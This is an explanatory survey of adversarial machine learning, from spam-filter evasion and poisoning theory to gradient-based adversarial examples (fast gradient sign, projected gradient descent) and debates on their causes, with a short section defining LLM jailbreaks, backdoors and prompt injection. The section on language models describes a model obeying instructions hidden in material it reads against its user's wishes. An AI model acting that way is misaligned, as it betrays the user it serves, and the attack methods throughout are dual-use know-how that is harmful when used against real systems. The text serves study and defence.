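# Lessons from early neural-network security and how they carry over to large language models

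## Background: learned systems, their attackers and the first attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people fool, corrupt or copy learned systems, and what designers can do about it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that grew out of a 2010 talk, still presented it as an emerging field. The first targets were spam filters. Image-recognising neural networks followed in the 2010s, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are now the main concern. Researchers disagree about how much of the older work carries over to language models. The vocabulary and assumptions of that work are easiest to see in the small systems where they started.

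### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter, for example, classifies each email as spam or legitimate. In a learned classifier, the programmer chooses only the general form of the sorting rule, which contains adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). A training procedure then sets their values using examples that people have already labeled with the correct class.

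To choose well, the procedure needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is on a given example. This is the loss: zero for a perfect answer, larger for worse ones. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the standard recipe, which is to pick the function f with the smallest total loss over the training examples:

f* = argmin Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its correct label and ℓ the loss.

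A neural network computes its output through layers of simple connected units, and training usually minimises its loss by gradient descent. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Someone can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which for an image means each pixel. The result shows which small changes to the image would push the output furthest towards a mistake.

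The recipe also assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data, an assumption Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. An attacker deliberately violates this assumption. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes this from ordinary drift. Some learning methods could already follow data as it changed over time, but they did not account for data that changes because of the classifier.

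### Language models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, then the software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Nearly all such models are transformers, an architecture in which each layer updates the representation of every token by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions that the network computes from the tokens themselves. The model is still a classifier, with the vocabulary entries as its classes, and the terms parameters, loss and gradient mean the same as they do for a spam filter.

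After the main training phase developers add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets the model to produce what safety training should prevent. Prompt injection involves a third party, who hides instructions in a web page, an email or some other material that the model reads, and the model then follows them against its user's wishes. So in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. (Instructions and reading matter reach the model as one stream of tokens, which is a large part of why prompt injection is hard to prevent.)

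### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Barreno and colleagues developed the classification that most later threat models in the field build on. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that monitors network traffic and flags possible break-ins.

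They sorted attacks first by influence. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack probes the finished system or studies it offline. They then sorted attacks by specificity, on a sliding scale from those that must get one particular intrusion through to those for which any intrusion will do. Finally, they sorted attacks by the kind of harm they do. An attack on integrity gets an intrusion past the detector as normal traffic. An attack on availability causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes useless and the administrators may switch it off.

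Biggio and Roli (2017) extended this scheme in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first decade. They used the names that are still used today, poisoning for an attack on the training data and evasion for one that changes the input to a finished model. They added privacy to integrity and availability, to cover attackers who want information about the model, its users or its data. They also made the attacker's knowledge a separate category with four parts: the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the classifier measures), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters.

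An attacker who knows all four can mount a white-box attack, which gives the defender a worst case to measure against. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. An attacker with partial knowledge may know the features and the type of algorithm, collect similar data, and train a surrogate, a stand-in model on which to prepare the attack. Biggio and Roli are wary of calling the black-box case "zero knowledge", because even a black-box attacker has to know, or find out, roughly what the system measures. For example, if a malware detector runs a program and monitors its behavior, padding the program with code that never executes won't change the verdict.

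Biggio (2025), in a lecture also titled *Wild Patterns*, arranges the known attacks by goal and by moment:

| Moment | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Evasion, including adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered so that the model makes a mistake) | Sponge attacks, inputs that waste computing time or energy | Copying the model; reconstructing training data; testing whether a record was in it |
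| Training | Targeted poisoning and backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger) | Indiscriminate poisoning, which ruins the model for everyone | Poisoning that makes later leaks easier |

A jailbreak fits fairly well in the evasion cell, but prompt injection has no single obvious place because the attacker may hide instructions to leak a user's files or to give a wrong answer.

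### Malicious errors and inverted networks

Two lines of work from the 1980s anticipated the two rows of that table, although neither had a real attacker in view.

The earlier form of the poisoning question is how much bad training data a learner can tolerate. Leslie Valiant raised it in 1985, within the mathematical theory of learning that he had founded. Kearns and Li (1988) gave a precise answer in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, each training example has a fixed probability β of being replaced by anything an adversary chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the data distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li had faulty teachers and unreliable transmission lines in mind, and they used an adversary to avoid assuming anything about the form of the errors.

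Write e for the share of mistakes that the finished classifier may make. Kearns and Li proved that, for nearly any interesting class of rules, no algorithm can succeed unless

β < e / (1 + e).

The proof uses two candidate rules that disagree only on certain rare examples, which make up a share e of the data. The adversary uses its corrupted examples as fake evidence for the wrong rule. Genuine evidence for the right rule arrives at the rate (1 − β)e and fake evidence at the rate β. When those rates are equal, which happens at β = e/(1 + e), the data look the same whichever rule is true, so more examples or computing power cannot help. For a classifier that must be 90 per cent accurate, e is 0.1 and the limit is about 9 per cent bad data. If the errors are random mislabellings instead, an efficient algorithm can tolerate any error rate below one half for some classes of rule, according to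 a result by Angluin and Laird that Kearns and Li cite.

The theorem is a worst-case result because it requires success on every possible distribution of data, and a real data set may be easier to learn from. Theorists still study the model. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with one in which a stronger adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt.

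The other line of work began with Williams (1986), *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, which used the gradient to adjust a trained network's input instead of its weights until the network produced a chosen output. Williams demonstrated the method on a network that turned spelling into sounds, running it backwards to guess spellings from sounds. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, arrived at the method independently and proposed using it to examine networks and test their reliability. Linden (1992), in the Usenet post *Re: Network Inversion*, added that inversion makes it easy to generate counterexamples very near the boundary between two classes, which a person could label correctly and add to the training set.

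An input found by inverting a network need not resemble anything in particular. According to *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, Kita and Nishikawa, 1999), Linden and Kindermann therefore also tried adding a penalty for distance from a given input. Lu and colleagues thought this unsound because the penalty conflicts with the aim of reaching the chosen output, and the search seldom finds the nearest input that produces it. They instead made the chosen output a strict requirement and minimised the distance subject to it. Apart from the motive, this is very nearly the problem researchers posed in 2014 when they looked for the smallest change that makes an image classifier fail.

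### Getting past a spam filter

Learned systems met real opponents in email. By 2003 many people used Bayesian filters, which learn from a user's own mail how strongly each word indicates spam. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, observed that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding more innocent-looking words or using fewer guilty-looking ones. They were trying both, but Graham was not very worried because his own filter was still catching over 99.7 per cent of spam.

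A toy example in Biggio's lecture shows both moves at once. A linear filter adds up the weights of the words it finds in a message and labels the message spam if the total is above zero. The message in the example urges its reader to start 2007 "with a bang" by buying a certain share.

| Word | Weight | Original message | Altered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | present | misspelt |
| bang | +1 | present | misspelt |
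| portfolio | +1 | present | present |
| winner | +1 | present | present |
| year | +1 | present | present |
| university | −3 | absent | absent |
| campus | −4 | absent | added |
| **Total** | | **+6, spam** | **−1, legitimate** |

Replacing a letter with a digit in "start" and "bang" hides the words from the filter but not from the reader, and lowers the total to +3. Adding "campus" lowers it to −1, and the message goes through. The weights aren't necessarily bad. "Campus" may really be a good sign of legitimate mail for someone who works at a university, and the filter could be very accurate on mail that isn't written to evade it. It fails here because the sender knows the weights and chooses words accordingly.

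The spammer does not need all three changes. The largest single change lowers the score by only 4, which is not enough, but adding "university" and "campus" together lowers it by 7 and leaves the advertisement perfectly spelt. The best set of changes depends on what each one costs the spammer, such as lost sales when an edit weakens the advertisement. Dalvi and colleagues formalised this problem by assigning a cost to every change and a value to passing the filter. Their attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes whose combined effect on the score exceeds the message's distance from the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

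Finding the exact optimum is as hard as the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most value into a limited weight and has no known fast general solution. Rounding the word scores makes it manageable. Dalvi and colleagues then adapted the filter to account for how the optimal spammer would change each message when it classifies email that looks camouflaged. In their spam experiments, this filter did far better than an ordinary one. Both results assume that each side knows all of the other's costs and parameters, which they concede is unlikely in practice.

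Earlier in 2004, at the MIT Spam Conference, John Graham-Cumming, who had written an email filter, showed how a spammer could beat a filter without access to its weights. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding some random words each time, according to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), which draws on a BBC report. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually identified the words that got the message past the first. This is now called a black-box attack with a surrogate model.

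He could see which copies arrived because he owned the inbox, an advantage a spammer usually lacks. In *spam classification breaker*, on a Python mailing list, Becker (2004) quotes Tim Peters, who pointed out that the useful words differ from one person's filter to the next and that a spammer must find them by this kind of probing. A filter shared by many users learns from more mail but loses that protection. Barreno and colleagues noted that anyone with access to a public copy can test messages against it first and count on the same verdict everywhere else.

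In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) analysed how well an attacker can evade a filter by querying it, starting with one message it blocks and one it passes. When the features vary continuously, the attacker changes the blocked message into the passed one, one feature at a time, until the filter's decision flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker finely adjusts that feature to produce a message just on the legitimate side of the threshold, then varies each other feature in turn. How far a feature has to move before the decision changes again reveals its weight relative to the first. The best attack then changes only the feature with the most weight relative to the loss to the attacker from changing it. Lowd and Meek proved that this method evades the filter with a total loss as close to the minimum as the attacker wishes, using a number of queries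 that grows only polynomially with problem size.

Because a word is either in an email or not, the filter is much harder to map. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But an attacker who only wants to change as few words as possible can start with a message that passes and work back towards the intended spam. Each step either undoes one difference between the two messages or replaces two differences with a single new one, and the attacker keeps it only if the filter still lets the result through. The final message differs from the intended spam by at most twice the minimum number of words. A filter can therefore be practically impossible to reconstruct and still be easy to evade, so keeping the model secret is weak protection.

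### Image spam, and reacting versus anticipating

Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began to put their sales pitch inside an attached image, where filters that weighed the words of an email could not read it. They sent large volumes of this image spam in 2006 and 2007. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted text that websites use to block automated programs. Defenders then used classifiers trained on visual features of the images. The volume of image spam eventually fell, but spammers moved on to other techniques.

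Biggio and Roli call this pattern reactive security. The attacker studies the defence and beats it, then the defender studies the new attack and patches against it, so each patch addresses an attack that has already happened. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008), who built such filters, recalled that statistical filters were supposed to end this cycle because they adapted by themselves, and complained that machine learning had fallen back into it.

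A proactive designer instead lists the plausible threats before releasing a system, simulates the attacks, adds countermeasures where they seem worthwhile, and repeats the process. Someone who had done this for a text filter in 2004 might well have asked what happens when a message contains no text, though that is easy to say in hindsight. A simulation covers only the attacks that somebody has thought of. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that if designers evaluate a learning algorithm against one particular type of attack, adversaries will come up with types that the evaluation left out. In 2025, Biggio still listed unforeseeable threats as an open problem.

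By about 2012 the subject had a name, a classification of attacks and a small body of theory, and researchers were starting to attack more capable models. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio et al., 2012) extended poisoning from the simple anomaly detectors of earlier studies to a widely used classifier. Evasion research had mostly stayed with linear filters, where an attacker can tell from the weights what to change. An attacker can't read this directly from the weights of a nonlinear model, and so needs the gradient.

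## Adversarial examples: using a model's gradient to find its mistakes

In the early 2010s, researchers increasingly suspected that nonlinear models might be harder to evade than linear ones. Some of the most striking evidence came from Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*. They built a detector that classifies PDF files by their structure rather than their content. Each feature records whether a certain kind of element, such as a script that runs when someone opens the file, occurs at a certain place in that structure. In laboratory tests, the detector caught 99.88 per cent of malicious files.

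Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own detector. They gave the attacker full knowledge of it, but assumed that an attacker can only add material to a malicious file, because removing anything might break it. Their strongest attack was mimicry. They took the harmless file that the detector classified as harmless most confidently, and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. Against a linear model the attack succeeded about half the time. Against a nonlinear one it raised the number of missed files from 28 to 30. (They give this as 0.025 per cent, although two in 5,000 is 0.04 per cent.)

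Both models were support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The linear version adds up weighted features, as the spam filters did. The nonlinear version compares a new file x with stored training examples xᵢ:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a harmless one, αᵢ is the example's learned weight, and b is a constant. The exponential is largest when x is close to xᵢ and falls toward zero as x moves away, at a rate set by γ. The model labels x malicious when the total is positive.

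Šrndić and Laskov admitted they had no rigorous explanation for the gap between the two models, but concluded that it must come from the nonlinear transformation, which is hard to invert. They also suggested that a model cannot be both easy to explain and hard to evade, since the most readable model they tried, a decision tree, was also the easiest to fool.

Biggio and Roli later pointed out that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the attack suited only the linear model. In a linear model, each feature moves the score by a fixed amount whatever else the file contains, so copying in many harmless features is a reasonable attack. In the nonlinear model, the effect of adding a feature depends on all the others, and the attack ignored this. The experiment shows that bulk copying fails against this particular nonlinear model, but not whether an attack designed for that model would also fail.

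### Following the gradient

The missing attack appeared the same year. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, treated evasion as an optimisation problem, and Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the file x that solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ ε

where d measures how much the attacker has changed and ε is the perturbation bound, the most change allowed.

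The attacker can solve this without inverting the nonlinear transformation, using only the gradient of g with respect to the input. For the support vector machine above, deriving that gradient takes one line of calculus. Moving down the gradient brings the file closer to stored harmless examples and further from stored malicious ones, and each example's influence depends on its distance from the file. For a neural network, the chain rule gives the gradient, as it does in training.

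The procedure computes the gradient at the current point and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If the step takes the point beyond ε, the procedure moves it back to the edge of the permitted region, which is called projection. It repeats this process until another step hardly lowers the score.

Biggio and colleagues tested this on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. Their features were counts of about 100 keywords that mark the objects in a file. The attacker could only raise the counts, so ε was the number of keywords added. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5 per cent of harmless files. Adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a malicious file past the linear model. Evading the nonlinear support vector machine took somewhat more keywords, but was still possible. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks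 on PDF detectors, this was the first demonstration that attackers could evade nonlinear malware detectors.

Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their gradient was nearly flat where they were confident. The networks in the experiment squashed their output, g, into the range from 0 to 1 with a function whose slope is g(1 − g). At the decision boundary, where g is 0.5, the slope is 0.25. Where the network is 99.9 per cent sure that a file is malicious, the slope is about 0.001, so a step barely changes the score and the search stops almost at once. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective that favours points resembling known harmless files. This term gave the search a direction to follow where the gradient was nearly flat, and the networks became much easier to evade. It also made attacks on the linear model less efficient, because it pulled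 them off the most direct path.

Twice in the same paper, a failed attack made a model look safer than it was. The first attack was unsuited to the nonlinear model, and the new attack stalled on the neural network.

The attacks also worked nearly as well without full access, because an attacker with only 100 files and the detector's verdicts on them could train a surrogate. Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), used this approach on PDFrate, a public online service. PDFrate combined the verdicts of 1,000 decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so the researchers ran the gradient attack on their own support vector machine and submitted the modified files to PDFrate. They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, nearly all of which PDFrate scored as 100 per cent likely to be malicious. The attack lowered the median score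 to between 29 and 34 per cent, depending on what the attacker knew.

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) showed that the original nonlinear detector could be evaded without using a gradient. Their program made random changes to a malicious file, ran the results to check that they still did harm, kept the variants with the most promising scores, and repeated the process. It found evasive versions of all 500 files they tried, both against PDFrate and against the detector that had missed only two extra files in 5,000. The program could delete and replace material as well as add it, and Xu and colleagues criticised earlier studies for assuming that attackers can only add. The 2013 result had therefore rested on a doubtful threat model as well as an unsuitable attack.

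### The same discovery in image networks

Meanwhile, a group based mostly at Google and New York University had arrived at gradient attacks while studying what deep networks learn. The first half of their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), examines whether single units inside a network stand for recognisable features. In the second half, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label. According to Biggio and Roli, the group expected to see changes in the background or in the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost impossible to see.

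In their formulation, x is an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, f is the classifier, and l is a wrong label of the attacker's choice. The task is to find the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line length of the change and m is the number of pixel values. This is very hard to solve exactly for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the strict requirement on the label with a penalty:

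minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises distance from the original image. If c is too high, the search may never reach the wrong label, and if it is too low, the search reaches the label but changes the image more than necessary. Trying a range of values gives the smallest change that works, or something close to it. For each value, the search minimised the expression with L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates a function's curvature from its successive gradients.

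The search succeeded on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried, in every network they studied. One was AlexNet, which had won the main image-recognition contest of 2012. AlexNet labeled altered photographs of quite different things, including a school bus, as "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues named these altered inputs adversarial examples. Many also caused errors in networks other than the one used to make them.

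Their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, show how adversarial examples differ from ordinary errors. One small network misclassified 1.64 per cent of digits that were not in its training data. Testing on more digits is enough to estimate how common these ordinary errors are. But a search could also find a misclassified image very close to practically every digit the network classified correctly. Such images hardly ever occur in natural data, so a low error rate on a test set does not reveal them.

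Adversarial examples also differ from random noise. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the same network's accuracy on its training digits from 100 per cent to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5 per cent of the digits. In another comparison, the classifier still got 51 per cent of the digits right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Someone who tested a model only by adding random noise would conclude that it was very stable.

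### Did the field begin in 2014?

The paper by Szegedy's group went online in December 2013 and appeared at a conference in 2014, which many later papers treat as the year the subject began. Biggio and Roli call this the field's primary misconception. They point to the spam-filter papers of 2004 and 2005, a 2007 workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and a regular workshop on AI and security that had reached its tenth edition by 2017. Before the spam work, researchers had already fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material.

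Part of the dispute comes from conflating two claims. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on deep learning, credits Szegedy's group with the first adversarial examples against deep networks, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits them with the first attack on deep image classifiers. Both statements are compatible with the earlier history, because the neural networks that Biggio's group attacked had a single hidden layer and classified PDF files. Their only demonstration on images made a support vector machine classify a handwritten 3 as a 7. That machine was linear according to the paper, but nonlinear according to Biggio's lecture.

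Contrary to the wider claim, researchers studied attacks on learned systems before 2014. Biggio and Roli have an obvious stake in saying so, but the dates support them. They also complain, more practically, that newcomers spent years rediscovering surrogate models and repeated projected steps. Still, the attacks did change in 2014. Earlier attackers had altered emails and files in ways that anyone could find by inspection, whereas the new examples looked identical to the originals and defeated the most admired models of the time. Even Biggio, who insists on a lecture slide that the field did not start in 2014, divides its history in the same lecture into a decade before adversarial examples and a decade after them.

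### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS finds very small changes but takes many steps for each image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy developed a one-step method, partly because they wanted attacks fast enough to use during training. Their derivation starts with a linear model.

Write w·x for the model's weighted sum on an input x. If an attacker adds a change η, the new score is

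w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose also that the attacker may change each input value by at most ε in either direction. This limits the largest single change, a measure of distance called the max norm or ℓ∞. The inputs contribute separately to the sum w·η, so the attacker can treat them one at a time. Where a weight is positive, raising the input by the full ε adds the most to the score. Where it is negative, lowering the input by ε does. The best change is therefore

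η = ε·sign(w)

where sign(w) is +1 or −1 for each weight. The score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. With n inputs and weights of average size m, that is εmn.

The chosen change has a large effect when n is large. Suppose an invented model has 150,528 inputs, the number of values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.007. Each input then moves the score by only 0.00007, but all the movements go the same way and add up to about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the movements cancel. The typical total is then about 0.03, because it grows with the square root of n instead of with n. The chosen change therefore has nearly 400 times the effect of a random change that is the same size at every pixel. With 100 inputs, the chosen change would shift the score by only 0.007.

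Suppose the model turns its score into a probability with the usual S-shaped logistic curve. A score of −5 corresponds to a probability of 0.7 per cent. Adding 10.5 raises the score to 5.5 and the probability to 99.6 per cent.

A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss J is roughly so:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient now plays the part that the weights played above, and the same argument gives the change that raises the loss most:

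η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one gradient computation, about as much computation as processing a single example during training. It gives the exact worst case for a two-class linear model, but only an approximation for a deep network. Researchers dispute whether the near-linear behaviour of deep networks is the reason adversarial examples exist.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on models of several kinds:

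| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear, two classes) | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Shallow softmax classifier (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

(A maxout network is one whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights all over an image, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.)

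On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and a person can easily see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each pixel in these images really means "ink" or "no ink", so a good classifier should handle the change, and that people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.1 refers to rescaled pixel values and is about a fifth of their normal spread. The change that people can't see comes from a separate demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large network for classifying photographs. It used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and this was enough to change the label.

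When the maxout network misclassified an altered digit, it gave the wrong label an average probability of 97.6 per cent, so its confidence was no help in detecting the attack.

### Projected gradient descent

The single step relies on the gradient at the original image and follows it all the way to the edge of the permitted region. In a nonlinear model the gradient changes along the way, and the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway there. The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent:

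1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input value by a small amount α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: pull any value that is now more than ε from its original back to that limit, and any value outside the valid range back into it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

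In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

where Π stands for the projection. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, with ε at 0.007 and α at 0.002. Four steps upwards would take it to 0.508, and the projection pulls it back to 0.507. If the gradient changes sign after the second step, the pixel turns round and heads down. The single-step method has no way of doing that. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label makes a small change to the recipe, and moves each value so as to lower the loss for that label.

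The loop is close to the one Biggio's group had used on PDF files, but it measures distance differently and omits the term for resembling harmless files. In his lecture, Biggio credits Kurakin and colleagues (2016) with the version for deep networks, and Madry and colleagues with adding the random start. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry's group ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, so the group conjectured that a model that withstands projected gradient descent will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

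This made the method the standard test of a model's robustness, but the conjecture depends on the gradients being informative. The neural networks of 2013 were easy to evade, yet they would have passed such a test wherever their output was flat.

### The nearest mistake and the most confident one

Szegedy's group and Biggio's group both used the model's gradient, but to solve different problems. Szegedy's group used a minimal-distance attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, even a narrow one. Biggio's group used a maximum-confidence attack, which limits the size of the change to ε and searches within that limit for the mistake the model makes with the most confidence.

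The invented linear model shows the difference between minimal-distance and maximum-confidence attacks. Its score starts at −5, and the label changes when the score passes zero. A minimal-distance attack changes each input by only 0.0033 and stops with the score barely above zero. A maximum-confidence attack uses the whole allowance of 0.007 and reaches a score of 5.5. If the defender then raises the threshold from 0 to 1, the first attack fails and the second still succeeds. Biggio and colleagues chose the second kind because no sensible attacker would stop at the boundary when going further has no drawback. A confident mistake prepared on a surrogate model is also more likely to carry over to the target.

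Biggio and Roli recommend measuring a model's security by plotting its accuracy as ε increases. They illustrate this with the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which classified a detergent bottle as a cup after small changes to the image. One defence rejected images whose internal features lay far from the training data. It helped at small values of ε but failed at larger ones, and a test at a single small value would have missed that failure.

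They also argue that minimal-distance attacks can describe only an average level of perturbation, which seems too strong. If a tester records the smallest successful change for every image, the share of images that need a change larger than ε is the accuracy at ε, which gives the same curve. Minimal-distance attacks do not, however, show how confident the model becomes in its mistakes, which matters once a defender adds thresholds or other checks.

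Both kinds of attack depend on how one measures distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Carlini and Wagner, develops attacks for three measures: the number of pixels changed, the straight-line length of the change, and the largest change to any one pixel. A limit on the number of pixels still allows a few glaring dots, while a limit on the largest change allows a faint alteration everywhere. None of them measures what a person would notice, although researchers often use them as if they did.

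Attackers outside the laboratory can't edit the pixels that a camera records. They have to change the physical object without changing the background, and the change has to work from different angles and in different light. Biggio's lecture cites two successful attacks of this kind. Sharif and colleagues (2016) fooled face-recognition systems with specially printed spectacle frames, and Eykholt and colleagues (2018) made a classifier misread road signs by putting stickers on them. The same approach works on sound. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner altered a recording of the sentence "without the dataset the article is useless" so that a speech-recognition program transcribed it as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

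## Why small changes mislead models, and whether architecture is the cause

A gradient attack finds a model's weak directions but doesn't explain why the model has them. When Szegedy's group published its altered photographs, researchers first guessed that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. Researchers have since proposed other causes, including nearly linear behavior in networks, the training data, the geometry of high-dimensional space, and the way networks store information.

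### Too linear, in too many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes mislead networks because networks are too linear. Their explanation uses the same premises as their one-step attack: a model has many inputs and responds almost linearly to each. Many tiny input changes therefore add up to a large change in the output. Networks are nearly linear largely by design, because near-linear units are easier to train.

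The attack's success fits this explanation, and because it also defeats shallow linear models, depth can't be the whole cause.

But the argument is incomplete, because the attacker's shift grows with the number of inputs and the model's original score can grow just as fast. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a toy example. The images are small squares, either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight noise on each of their 3,072 values. A linear classifier that adds up the values withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every one of them, because every value also pushes the original score toward the right class.

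Nakkiran then trained a deep network on 10,000 such images, about a tenth of them with the wrong label, until it fitted nearly all the labels. A change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels made it vulnerable.

Linearity in many dimensions therefore makes a model vulnerable to small changes only if the model also relies on many inputs that each carry weak evidence. The linear argument doesn't explain why training would produce such a model.

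### Useful features that people ignore

One answer is that weak evidence is still evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

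E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary data sets are full of such features and that training reinforces anything predictive, whether or not people can see it. On this view, a network can be vulnerable even if nothing went wrong in training.

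Their main experiment started with an ordinary network and the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each training image, they picked a new class, altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that people see as a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images.

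| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, repeated by Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, images unaltered | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| New class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 per cent. The last row is more convincing than the random version. If the rule relabels every dog as a cat, the visible shape of a dog is evidence for the wrong answer, so a network that learned from shapes would do worse than chance. In the random version, the alterations can carry faint traces of ordinary visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such traces.

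Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without altering any images. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and kept its wrong labels. A new network trained only on those mistakes scored 49.7 per cent on the real test. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the labels leak the first network's features, which is their own thesis. For example, if the first network labels a horse on grass a "frog", the new network learns that green suggests frogs. This explanation seems right, but people can see green grass, so Wallace's result weakens the inference that the new network must have learned something people can't see because it learned something.

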